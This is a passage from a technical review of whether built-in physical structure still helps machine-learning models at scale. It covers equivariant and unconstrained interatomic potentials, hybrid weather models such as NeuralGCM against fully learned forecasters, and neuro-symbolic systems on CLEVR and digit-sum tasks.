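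Weaker ways of introducing the symmetry did not change the compute exponent. The symmetry penalty described earlier slightly improved the data exponent but worsened the model-size exponent, which may be why the compute exponent stayed the same. Averaging the unconstrained network's predictions over rotated copies of each molecule lowered its error slightly, and the benefit levelled off at about 32 copies.

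Augmentation also helped less here than on the colliding objects. With 1% of the data and 100 passes over it, the unconstrained network overfitted. Training on rotated copies prevented the overfitting and restored the network's usual exponent of 0.14, but eSEN's lead still grew with compute.

These were academic-scale experiments. The largest eSEN had 3.7 million parameters and the largest unconstrained network had 79 million, and each model had to fit on one graphics processor. By the 6ND rule, the biggest unconstrained run took about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, less than a twentieth of Brehmer and colleagues' largest budget. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a plain transformer, but its loss stopped falling almost immediately, so their comparison doesn't include the general-purpose architecture that has benefited most from scale elsewhere.

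### Models that dropped the symmetry

The best-known counterexample is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Brehmer and colleagues report that its developers found no benefit from equivariance and relied on augmentation instead. They report the same of a 2023 system by Wang, Elhag and colleagues that generates conformers, the three-dimensional shapes a molecule can take.

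AlphaFold 3's accuracy is weak evidence about scaling, because its developers changed several things at once. Vigl (2026), in the particle physics talk *Machine-Learning Scaling Laws for LHC Physics*, put AlphaFold 1 at 20–30 million parameters and AlphaFold 3 at 500–700 million, with less built-in structure in each version. This comparison cannot separate the effect of removing structure from the effect of making the model more than ten times larger.

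Interatomic potentials allow closer comparisons. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) first estimated which symmetries a network could learn from transformed copies. They assumed that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström (Å), a hundred-billionth of a metre. An atom 4 Å from the centre can rotate to any point on a sphere with an area of about 200 square Å, so covering the sphere at that resolution takes about 20,000 copies. A large dataset already contains many similar groups of atoms in different orientations, which makes that number manageable.

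Other symmetries are much harder to learn than rotation. Thirty neighbouring atoms can be listed in 30! orders, or about 3 × 10³², and a molecule in open space can sit in unlimited positions. Nearly all current designs therefore build in symmetry under reordering and translation, including those that leave rotation to be learned. The argument over interatomic potentials is mostly about rotation, which is fairly easy to learn, so a model that doesn't build it in still has a lot of built-in structure.

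Bigi and colleagues trained a network called PET, which has no built-in rotational symmetry, with up to 730 million parameters. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark that tests whether models can identify stable materials, PET scored 0.924 and eSEN scored 0.925. On a collection of small molecules, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. PET made three times as many passes over the data as eSEN because it had to learn the symmetry, but each pass took less compute. Bigi and colleagues estimate from the running speeds that both networks needed about the same training compute.

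Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, removed even the list of neighbouring atoms. They trained a standard language model architecture on the raw coordinates of 4 million structures, applying random rotations, and compared it with a small eSEN trained on the same structures with a similar number of FLOPs. Energy errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

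| | eSEN | Plain transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Training FLOPs | About 10²⁰ | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Energy error (meV) | 130 | 118 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| Time per prediction (100 atoms) | 26 ms | 17 ms |

The transformer's energy error was 9% lower, but its force error was 41% higher. It ran faster despite having over 150 times as many parameters, because graphics processors handle its large, regular calculations well. The result shows that the transformers in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study failed because of how they were trained, rather than because of a general limit. Kreiman and colleagues first trained theirs to predict rounded values, as a language model predicts tokens, and then to predict exact ones.

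They also examined how strongly each atom's description depended on other atoms. This dependence fell with distance, roughly as 1/r² in early layers, like electrical force, and as 1/r in later ones, like electrical energy. Most of the drop came between 6 and 12 Å, about where designers usually stop counting atoms as neighbours. The network had apparently learned some of the structure that designers normally supply, but this evidence comes from a post-hoc analysis, which doesn't make the whole prediction interpretable.

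### When geometric features stop helping

In *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested how the value of built-in geometry changes with scale. Their network, AllScAIP, has to learn rotational symmetry from data, but two optional features give it the angles and distances between atoms. They trained versions with and without both features on 4 million and 102 million structures.

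| Parameters | Training structures | Force error with features (meV/Å) | Without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | 9.35 | 10.21 | 9% |
| 35 million | 102 million | 6.61 | 7.22 | 9% |
| 85 million | 4 million | 6.88 | 7.55 | 10% |
| 85 million | 102 million | 5.10 | 5.23 | 3% |

The features lost most of their value only when both the network and the dataset were large. In that case, the version without them had a slightly lower energy error, 0.64 meV per atom compared with 0.67, and ran about 3.6 times as fast. More data did not change the smaller network's reliance on the features, which suggests that a network needs spare capacity as well as examples to learn the geometry.

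A third component of AllScAIP, which lets every atom exchange information with every other atom at any distance, remained useful as the data grew. In the larger network without the geometric features, removing this component raised the force error by 12% with 4 million structures and by 18% with 102 million. The component adds flexibility rather than a constraint, so its lasting value fits Sutton's advice.

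The experiment does not directly test equivariance, because neither version of AllScAIP had it. Qu and colleagues kept several other constraints, including translation, reordering and conservation of energy, because they expected these to be harder to learn precisely.

Some models drop energy conservation too. A network can calculate forces as the slope of its predicted energy, which guarantees conservation, or predict them directly, which is two to three times as fast. Creed and colleagues report that Orb-v3, which predicts forces directly and has no built-in rotational symmetry, can match equivariant networks on properties that depend on the fine shape of the energy surface. But they warn that direct forces can make long simulations unstable. Bigi and colleagues found that models with direct forces often did worse in practice than energy-based models with the same or higher test error.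 They recommend using direct forces mainly in the first stage of training, before switching to forces derived from the energy.

### What approximate symmetry leaves out

Symmetry learned from data is only approximate. When Kreiman and colleagues rotated molecules, the transformer's predicted forces rotated with them almost correctly, with an average similarity above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) applies a much stricter test, on which networks with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98, and mostly 1.000. PET, Orb and AllScAIP, which lack it, scored close to zero. Scale does not reliably fix this kind of error. Among models without built-in mirror symmetry, some learned it to machine precision and others failed to, and training set size alone did not predict which.

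In simulations of titanium, a tiny symmetry violation can change the result. One of titanium's crystal forms, body-centred cubic, is unstable at low temperature. In an exactly symmetric model the forces on its atoms cancel, so a simulation that starts in this form stays in it. Small errors in PET's symmetry keep the forces from cancelling exactly, and the crystal collapses into a different form. Bigi and colleagues point out that this can be useful, because the original form is unstable. But it can also cause errors in software that classifies crystals by their symmetry. After PET adjusted about 257,000 crystals using energy-based forces, only 70% still had their original symmetry by a strict standard, compared with 88% when the tolerance was ten times looser.

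Errors from approximate symmetry are easy to remedy. A user can average predictions over several rotations, remove forces that violate a known crystal symmetry, or rotate the molecule randomly at each step of a simulation so that the errors don't build up in one direction. Approximate symmetry is therefore good enough for many purposes, but the user has to know when to correct the errors.

### Particle jets

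Particle physics has similar symmetries and far more simulated data. Proton collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider produce quarks and gluons, which give rise to sprays of particles called jets. Physicists train networks to identify which kind of particle started each jet, and some of these networks have symmetries built in, such as those of relativity.

Vigl fitted a scaling law to general-purpose transformers for this task and tested it by training a network of 86 million parameters on 7.7 billion jets. The training took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a few hundred times the compute used to train the current models he describes. The network improved as the law predicted, and he concludes that performance depends mainly on scale.

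That conclusion goes further than the evidence on symmetry, because Vigl did not measure how symmetric networks scale. A plain transformer can improve steadily while a symmetric one improves faster, so his results don't settle which would perform better at scale. He lists the comparison as a project that an AI agent might complete in a week on eight graphics processors. He himself advises only that designers keep built-in structure that works well with scaling and avoid structure that hinders it.

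The talk also describes a case where readable structure reduced performance. In the usual search for pairs of Higgs bosons, one network reduces each jet to a single number, the probability that it came from a Higgs boson, and a second network uses only those numbers and a few basic measurements. Physicists can easily interpret the probability, but it leaves out other information about the jet. Passing on 128 unlabelled numbers instead, training both networks together and adding more pretraining increased the statistical strength of the search by 40%. That gain comes from all three changes together, but Vigl identifies the single probability as a bottleneck. Unlike rotational symmetry, using it relies on the false assumption that one probability contains everything the later analysis needs.

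### Why the results disagree

Differences between the baselines probably explain much of the disagreement. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained network was a simple five-layer design, because adding more layers made it worse. Its exponent of 0.142 doesn't necessarily apply to other networks without rotational symmetry. PET and the plain transformer are much stronger baselines. When Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers with closely matched designs, the exponents were about the same and only the constant factor differed. Creed and colleagues note that the benefits of equivariance often disappear when researchers account for the extra parameters it adds.

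If Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves continued to 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the unconstrained network's loss would be about 25 times eSEN's. At that scale, Kreiman and colleagues found a transformer 9% better than eSEN on energy and 41% worse on forces. The two results are not directly comparable, because they reused a dataset of 4 million structures many times, and a shortage of fresh data may have held eSEN back. Still, a 25-fold advantage over every unconstrained design looks very unlikely, so either the gap stops growing or a better unconstrained baseline removes most of it.

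How compute is measured has a less consistent effect. Counting FLOPs favours equivariant networks when their operations run slowly, as with GATr, and the plain transformer's speed gives it a further advantage over eSEN in practice. But eSEN also had the best exponent when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time, so slow operations cannot explain the whole disagreement. The comparison may also change as software improves, since engineers have put much more effort into making ordinary transformers fast.

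Finally, how a study weighs energy against force can affect which network appears to scale better. Forces have directions, so they depend more on detailed geometry than energies do. In AllScAIP, removing the angle feature mainly increased force errors, while removing the distance feature mainly increased energy errors. This fits the plain transformer's mixed result.

No study has yet varied these factors one at a time. Creed and colleagues, who include developers of both equivariant and unconstrained models, consider it an open question whether built-in physics remains an advantage at extreme scale. The existing evidence does show that a true constraint can help even when data are plentiful, contrary to the simplest version of the common view. For colliding objects, the advantage lasted with practically unlimited data, and for molecules it grew over the range that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested.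 But some unconstrained models now match equivariant ones, so built-in rotational symmetry is not necessary for leading accuracy, at least when designers keep the symmetries that are much harder to learn.

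## Conventional simulators with learned parts

A hybrid model combines a conventional solver with some learned parts. Unlike the equation in a physics-informed loss, the solver's equations are part of the finished model, so they contribute to every prediction and people can read them.

Weather and climate are a good test because developers have trained hybrid and fully learned models on much the same data. Most use ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, so even fully learned models trained on it depend on physics.

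### NeuralGCM, step by step

A general circulation model, or GCM, simulates the whole atmosphere. It divides the air into boxes, and its solver calculates how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change under the laws of fluid motion and heat. A box can be more than 100 kilometres wide, so most clouds are too small for the solver to represent. Conventional GCMs estimate the effects of these clouds with simplified formulas that scientists tune by hand.

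Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, replaced those formulas with a neural network. In their hybrid, NeuralGCM, the state of the atmosphere x changes at the rate

dx/dt = solver(x) + network(each column of x, sunlight, sea)

A forecast starts with an encoder, which converts ERA5 data to the solver's vertical levels. The solver calculates the large-scale changes, including the effects of gravity and the Earth's rotation. The network takes as input one vertical column of air at a time, along with the sunlight reaching it and the sea temperature and ice below. It returns the changes due to clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale motion, using the same weights for every column. The program adds the two sets of changes, advances the simulation by a short time step and repeats. A decoder then converts the result into a forecast.

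Earlier hybrids trained the network separately and then inserted it into a solver, which could make simulations drift or break down. If a network's temperature correction were wrong by 0.01 °C every half hour, the error would barely show in a test of one step but could add up to 2.4 °C over five days. Kochkov and colleagues wrote a solver whose derivatives software can calculate, so training can trace an error in a five-day forecast back through hundreds of steps to the network's weights. They started training on six-hour forecasts and gradually lengthened them, because the untrained model was too inaccurate for longer ones.

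A person can read the solver's equations, and they pass the test of intrinsic interpretability because changing one changes the forecast. Since only the solver moves moisture sideways, scientists can also separate moisture that the wind brought in from moisture that a column gained or lost locally. But the network and the learned corrections in the encoder and decoder are opaque. The original version predicted only the combined effect of rain and evaporation, so it could not separate the two.

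The learned part can be interpretable. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes a version of the ICON-A climate model that represents an unresolved process with equations found by a search program. The equations improved agreement with observations once scientists retuned them together with the model's existing formulas.

### Forecasts over days

Kochkov and colleagues compared NeuralGCM with two fully learned forecasters, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and with ECMWF's physics models on 732 forecasts from 2020. For the first one to three days, NeuralGCM and GraphCast had the lowest errors, and which was better depended on the variable. NeuralGCM's forecasts were less blurry, although GraphCast's grid was almost three times finer.

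After about a week, tiny differences in the starting weather grow large enough to make a single forecast unreliable. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. NeuralGCM's ensemble had lower errors than ECMWF's physics ensemble for almost all variables, heights and lead times up to 15 days.

Fully learned forecasters now produce ensembles too. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested Google's GenCast and its newer WeatherNext 2 on temperatures over land throughout 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's error was 25% lower than the physics ensemble's, and GenCast's was 17% lower. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's error by 14%, so weather services can already close much of the gap by correcting their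 raw forecasts.

These results don't show whether NeuralGCM is better than WeatherNext 2, because the two studies used different years and variables. ECMWF also has its own fully learned forecaster, AIFS. *WP-MIP* (2026), a project supported by the World Meteorological Organization, is collecting physics-based, hybrid and fully learned forecasts in one database so researchers can compare them directly.

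### Cost and stability over years

NeuralGCM with grid boxes 1.4° wide simulates 70,000 days in 24 hours on one of Google's AI chips. X-SHiELD, a physics model detailed enough to represent large storm clouds, simulates 19 days in the same time on 13,824 processor cores. Most of the reduction in computation comes from NeuralGCM's coarser grid, which the learned part makes accurate enough to use.

A fully learned model can be faster still. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) built one, ACE2, to simulate decades of climate. It simulates about 1,500 years in a day, roughly eight times as many as NeuralGCM. The ratio is approximate because the models use different grids.

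Known equations don't guarantee a stable simulation. NeuralGCM finished 35 of 37 two-year simulations without breaking down, but only 22 of 37 forty-year simulations on a coarser grid. ACE2 can run stably for any number of steps, but it also has some built-in structure, since it exactly conserves the total mass of dry air and moisture.

### Warmer oceans

The equations of motion still hold in a warmer climate, so a hybrid should have an advantage there. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared two hybrids, both versions of NeuralGCM, with six fully learned models. Developers trained the models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, with small exceptions, and gave them observed sea temperatures up to 2024. They then repeated the simulations with every ocean 2 °C or 4 °C warmer.

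Nobody knows the right answer for such an ocean, so Henn and colleagues used a conventional physics model, GFDL-CM4, as a guide. Physics models predict that land warms more than the sea.

| Model | Type | Warming of 2015–2024 | Response to much warmer oceans |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Hybrid | Captured well | Close to the physics model |
| DLESyM | Fully learned | Captured well | Close to the physics model |
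| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Fully learned | Captured well | Warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 | Fully learned | Captured less well | Too little warming at sea, and cooling over land |

The hybrid was among the best models, but so was DLESyM, which is fully learned, although its training data included the first 18 months of the test period. Most of the models matched the historical climate in ERA5 more closely than GFDL-CM4 did, partly because ERA5 was their training data. Doing well on past climate therefore did not ensure a plausible response to a warmer one.

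The hybrid NeuralGCM fails to match the warming in physics models when the oceans are much warmer. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) compared it with seven physics models in 36-year simulations. With oceans 2 °C warmer, NeuralGCM's air near the surface warmed by 0.97 °C for each degree of ocean warming. With oceans 4 °C warmer, it warmed by only 0.75 °C per degree, compared with 1.05 °C in the physics models. Chen and colleagues expected some shortfall because NeuralGCM does not simulate how the land responds.

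Rainfall increased by about 4.1% per degree of warming in NeuralGCM, fairly close to the 3.4% in the physics models. The winds matched less well. For each degree of warming, the southern jet stream moved 0.38° of latitude towards the pole in the physics models but 0.64° towards the equator in NeuralGCM. Chen and colleagues trace such wind errors largely to wrong temperatures high in the atmosphere. A solver can apply the right equations of motion and still produce the wrong winds if the learned part contributes the wrong heating.

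NeuralGCM, the hybrid, seems to handle milder changes more easily. When Kochkov and colleagues tested forecasts for the five years after training ended, GraphCast's error tended to grow with each year, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend.

### Record-breaking weather

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about record-breaking weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) identified places and times in 2020 when temperature or wind broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. They found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. Across all weather, the learned models GraphCast and Fuxi generally beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast, but in the record-breaking cases HRES beat GraphCast, Fuxi and Pangu-Weather at almost all lead times.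 The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old record.

Wessel and colleagues object that the comparison mixes two kinds of forecast. The learned models minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town has an 80% chance of 34 °C and a 20% chance of 40 °C, and its record is 38 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 35.2 °C, so it never predicts a record. A single physics run might predict 40 °C on a fifth of such days, which is how often it happens.

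This explains why the learned models predicted too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking days. On a 40 °C day in the example, a forecast of the average is wrong by 4.8 °C. A run drawn at random from the same odds has a typical error of 5.4 °C, because it usually gives 34 °C. So HRES probably had another advantage on those days, such as its finer grid or a tendency towards extreme values.

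Comparing ensembles avoids the problem because each system then gives a probability of a record. Wessel and colleagues did this for record heat in 2022.

| Ensemble | Error in the probability of record heat, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | Baseline | 39–45% |
| Physics, statistically corrected | 14% lower | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% lower | 11–21% |
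| WeatherNext 2 | 24% lower | 9–17% |

The learned models' advantage on extreme heat shrank with lead time, from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days.

The comparison depends heavily on the reference data. The table uses ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, which contain 795,818 cases of record heat. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. Judged against ERA5, the physics ensemble did better than the two learned models on some forecasts of records. Judged against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better, by 7% to 19%.

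This is stronger evidence about warnings of record heat than a comparison of single forecasts, but it covers only one variable in one year. ECMWF has also made its physics ensemble more detailed since 2022. Neither study included a hybrid in its main comparison, so they don't show whether keeping the equations helps predict records.

### Storms stronger than any in training

A temperature that London has never reached can be ordinary in Spain, so a network trained on the whole globe may have learned from weather similar to a local record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran a stricter test by removing strong storms from the training data.

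Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, a fully learned forecaster, and measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For the second, they removed every moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which excluded roughly Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. For the third, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

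The versions trained with strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well. The version trained without them forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa, and it predicted that storms already strong at the start of a forecast would weaken. All three were about equally accurate on ordinary weather, so the usual overall scores would not have revealed the problem.

FourCastNet could transfer some of what it had learned between oceans. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the network still predicted that storms in that ocean would intensify, though less accurately than with all the data. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help, because different processes drive them.

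The network probably failed mainly because its training data lacked strong storms, rather than because it needed more physics. Sun and colleagues found that its storms violated a basic balance between pressure and wind near the centre even when the training data included strong storms, so the violation doesn't explain the failure. They also warn against assuming, without similar tests, that hybrids such as NeuralGCM do better.

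Newer models do well on storms of familiar strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use beat the physics ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than across the globe. But their storms stayed close in strength to those in ERA5, which understates the strongest ones. By Sun and colleagues' threshold, ERA5 has 20 Category 5 storms in six years, whereas the real average is five to seven a year. In a talk, Zhang and colleagues summarised earlier comparisons in which learned models predicted cyclones' paths better than HRES, while operational physics-based forecasts predicted their intensity better.

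### A trillion numbers from one climate

FourCastNet's training data contain 20 variables at about a million points, four times a day for 37 years. That is about 1.1 trillion numbers, close to the 1.4 trillion tokens that Chinchilla trained on. But the weather at one point is much like the weather at neighboring points, and much like the weather at the same point six hours later. The data contain only 37 winters, a few major El Niños (periodic warmings of the tropical Pacific) and one gradual rise in global temperature.

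Sun and colleagues' experiment separates the amount of data from its variety. Removing a random quarter of the data did no visible harm, but removing the quarter with strong storms took away an ability the model could not learn from the rest. A model can therefore have plenty of data for predicting tomorrow's weather but little for predicting the strongest storms or the weather in a warmer climate.

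More compute can't fix this by itself, because some of the necessary information isn't in the data. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together over the period, so the record provides little evidence of what each does alone. ACE2 reproduced 80 years of warming, but Watt-Meyer and colleagues found its responses unrealistic in some respects when they changed carbon dioxide and sea temperature separately. Henn and colleagues left carbon dioxide out of the inputs because a network can infer the date from its steady rise and memorise when each El Niño happened. Leaving it out probably explains why ACE2.1 missed much of the recent warming.

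The learned parts of hybrids have the same problem. In recent decades the upper atmosphere has cooled, mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss, while the oceans have warmed. NeuralGCM has neither gas as an input. When Chen and colleagues warmed its oceans, the air high above the tropics cooled far more than in physics models, probably because the network had learned to treat ocean warming as a cause of the cooling that happened alongside it. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) describes the hope that a hybrid's network, being responsible for only a few processes, is more likely to learn the physics than correlations that would fail in a changing climate. NeuralGCM's results support that hope for moderate warming, but much less for warming of 4 °C.

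### Simulated weather as training data

Such scarcity may be temporary, because physics models can generate weather that nobody has observed. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on simulations of other climates and of record-breaking events. FourCastNet's results offer some support for this idea, since it forecast extreme cyclones much better when its training data included storms of that strength.

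In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) show one way to make such examples. They took Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used a weather model to work backwards and find small changes in the starting conditions that would alter its path. The altered storm turned west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's.

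The quality of a simulated storm depends on the model that produces it. Sun and colleagues point out that generative networks have not yet produced physically realistic extremes beyond those in their training data, so they favour physics-based simulators. Researchers using these simulators still have to place an artificial storm in realistic global weather without causing errors elsewhere. Physics models also have persistent errors, which a network trained on their output could learn.

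Models may also learn more from the existing record if they are trained better. GenCast and WeatherNext 2 learned to predict a range of outcomes instead of an average, and they gave useful probabilities of record heat without training on simulated extremes. Wessel and colleagues accept that such models could still fail further beyond the training data. Kochkov and colleagues see a limit in their own method for climate, because some processes, such as how clouds respond to warming, have so little effect over a few days that a model trained on short forecasts may never learn them.

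## Symbols, rules and programs joined to neural networks

NeuralGCM joins a neural network to equations, while a neuro-symbolic system joins one to explicit symbols, such as the steps of a program, a logical rule or the lines of a proof. Some designs put the symbols inside the model, so that every answer passes through them. Others use them in training, where a rule determines which network outputs would fit a known answer. Symbols can also stay outside the model, in a program that checks its finished output. Where the symbols sit affects scaling, because a symbolic step inside a model limits the answers it can give, whereas an outside checker limits only which answers people accept.

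### A question turned into a program

Much of the early evidence about symbols inside a model comes from CLEVR, a 2017 dataset of about 700,000 questions on computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A program generated each question from one of 90 templates, so researchers know the correct reasoning steps as well as the answers.

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built a system that recovers those steps. Suppose someone asks whether the red object left of the green cube has the same shape as the purple object. Image networks first find the objects and list each one's color, shape, size, material and position in three dimensions.

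| Object | Colour | Shape | Position from left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Cube | 3rd |
| 2 | Red | Sphere | 1st |
| 3 | Red | Cylinder | 4th |
| 4 | Purple | Cube | 2nd |

Another network translates the question into a program, and ordinary Python code runs the program on the list.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Select green objects, then cubes | Object 1 |
| Find everything to its left | Objects 2 and 4 |
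| Keep the red ones | Object 2 |
| Look up its shape | Sphere |
| Select purple objects and look up the shape | Cube |
| Compare the two shapes | Different, so the answer is no |

A person can check every line of the trace to see whether a wrong answer came from the image networks misreading an object or the question network writing the wrong program. The trace does not show why a network made the mistake, because these networks are as opaque as any others.

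Yi and colleagues trained the image networks on 4,000 pictures with labelled objects. They gave the question network a few questions paired with correct programs, then let it try programs on other questions and rewarded it for right answers. Accuracy was 74% with 90 example programs, 90% with 180 and 99.8% with 270. A leading rival, TbD, learned from 700,000 programs and reached 99.1%. Yi's system needed few example programs, but its trial-and-error stage used all the questions and answers in the training set.

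*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for example programs and for labels of colour and shape. Each step in the system gives every object a probability, such as 0.97 that object 1 is a green cube, instead of a yes or no. Training can then trace a wrong answer back through the program to the image network. The system trains on short questions about simple scenes before harder ones. People still had to write the list of possible operations and label the outlines of objects for the network that finds them.

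### What ten times the data changed

Mao and colleagues compared their system with TbD and with MAC, an attention-based network that needs no example programs.

| System | Accuracy with 10% of the images | Accuracy with all the images |
|---|---|---|
| Concept learner | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| MAC | 67.3% | 98.9% |
| TbD | 54.2% | 99.1% |

MAC made about 30 times as many errors as the concept learner with a tenth of the images, and 1.4 times as many with all of them. The common view predicts this pattern, although accuracy so close to 100% makes any remaining difference hard to measure. In 2017, a network described in *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* had already beaten the leading systems on the full dataset without using program labels, which many of those systems did use.

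These networks are now obsolete, but their results show that the benefit of symbols depended on what the test varied. When Mao and colleagues trained on short questions and scenes with fewer than six objects, then tested on longer questions and larger scenes, the concept learner's accuracy stayed at about 99% while TbD's fell from 98.8% to 91.9%. Both systems had question networks trained on the full dataset, so the test mainly measured how well they could carry out a long program, a step that symbols make exact.

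Symbols did not protect the image networks in the same way. Yi and colleagues trained their system on pictures in which cubes and cylinders had different colours, then tested it with the colours swapped. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, below the 78.8% scored by FiLM, a network without explicit programs. The image network had learned to recognise shapes by their colour. Because the system was modular, the team could find the fault and retrain only the shape recogniser on grey pictures, which raised accuracy on the swapped colours to 98.4%.

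The list of operations is another limit. When people wrote their own questions about the same pictures, Yi and colleagues' system reached 60% accuracy with 100 example programs, compared with 39% for IEP, a network that also writes programs but carries them out with learned components. With 18,000 programs, both reached 67%. By then, more examples no longer helped the symbolic system, perhaps because people ask things that its operations cannot express. If so, the list of operations acts like a partly false constraint and raises the error floor.

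### Videos of colliding objects

The CLEVRER dataset pairs videos of similar objects colliding with questions about what would have happened if one of them had been missing. Symbolic systems led at first. Then Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, trained a more general model, a transformer called Aloe. It answered 75.6% of these questions correctly, compared with 42.2% and 46.5% for two symbolic systems, and matched the earlier best results with 40% less training data.

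Aloe did have some structure. A separate network first split each frame into objects, without labels, and the transformer worked on those objects instead of image patches. When Ding and colleagues replaced the objects with ordinary image features, accuracy on the same questions fell to 32.4%. Dividing the scene into objects was apparently useful, while the hand-written logic was not. Applying that logic to another video dataset would also have meant rewriting it, whereas Aloe needed no changes.

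The lead on CLEVRER changed again a year later, when the system in *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language* (2021) reached the best overall accuracy. The system reconstructs the scene with an explicit model of motion and collisions, and combines this with object labels and a program executor. Its advantage was large with only 20% of the data. Unlike the earlier symbolic systems, it had built-in physics that was true of the videos, which a physics simulator had produced.

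### Learning digits from their sums

Rules can also replace labels. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) trained a network to read handwritten digits without labels for individual digits. Each example was a pair of digit images and their sum, and the system had a rule defining the sum as the first digit plus the second.

Suppose the sum is 3. The network gives the first image a 60% chance of being a 1 and a 40% chance of being a 2, and gives the second a 30% chance of being a 1 and a 70% chance of being a 2. Under the rule, the probability of the correct sum is

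0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

Training changes the network's weights to raise this number. The number rises at a rate of 0.7 with the probability that the first image is a 1, and at a rate of 0.3 with the probability that it is a 2, so training moves the network towards reading the image as a 1. Over thousands of pairs, the network comes to read the images as the digits that fit all the sums.

The baseline was a network that classified both images together by their sum. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) reports that with 30,000 pairs, the system with the rule was more accurate, but the gap was "not immense". That system has only ten digits to learn, each with about 6,000 images, while the baseline has to learn 100 combinations with about 300 examples of each. With two-digit numbers, there are 10,000 combinations but still only ten digits. The value of the rule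 therefore depends less on the size of the dataset than on how many parts the problem combines, much like the value of the built-in windows in Favero and colleagues' analysis.

### Why rules are expensive to learn through

To calculate the probability of an answer, these systems have to add up the probabilities of every combination of symbols that would produce it. There are four ways to get 3 by adding two digits, but up to a quadrillion ways to get a given total by adding two 15-digit numbers. In general, the task is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle, and the work can grow very rapidly with the number of symbols.

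*DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) measured how far several systems could scale within 24 hours of training. In this table, the digits column gives the length of each of the two numbers.

| System | 4 digits | 15 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStochLog | 92.7% in 141 minutes | Timed out | Timed out |
| DeepSoftLog | 93.5% in 880 minutes | 77.1% in 1,325 minutes | Timed out |
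| EXAL (approximate) | 91.8% in 32 minutes | 73.3% in 145 minutes | Timed out |
| DeepProofLog | 94.0% in 25 minutes | 80.8% in 42 minutes | 37.8% in 106 minutes |

DeepProofLog stores and reuses the results of smaller problems that many combinations share, much as a person doing long addition on paper has to remember only the carry when moving to the next column. This works when the rules break down into steps like these. When they don't, Jiao and colleagues sample possible proofs instead, but the sampling version got no sums right on 100-digit numbers.

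The accuracy in the table falls for longer numbers because a sum is correct only if the network reads every digit correctly, and two 100-digit numbers contain 200 digit images. The network read individual digits no worse in the longer sums. The 37.8% accuracy for 100-digit numbers corresponds to about 99.5% on each image, and the 94.0% for short numbers corresponds to about 99.2%.

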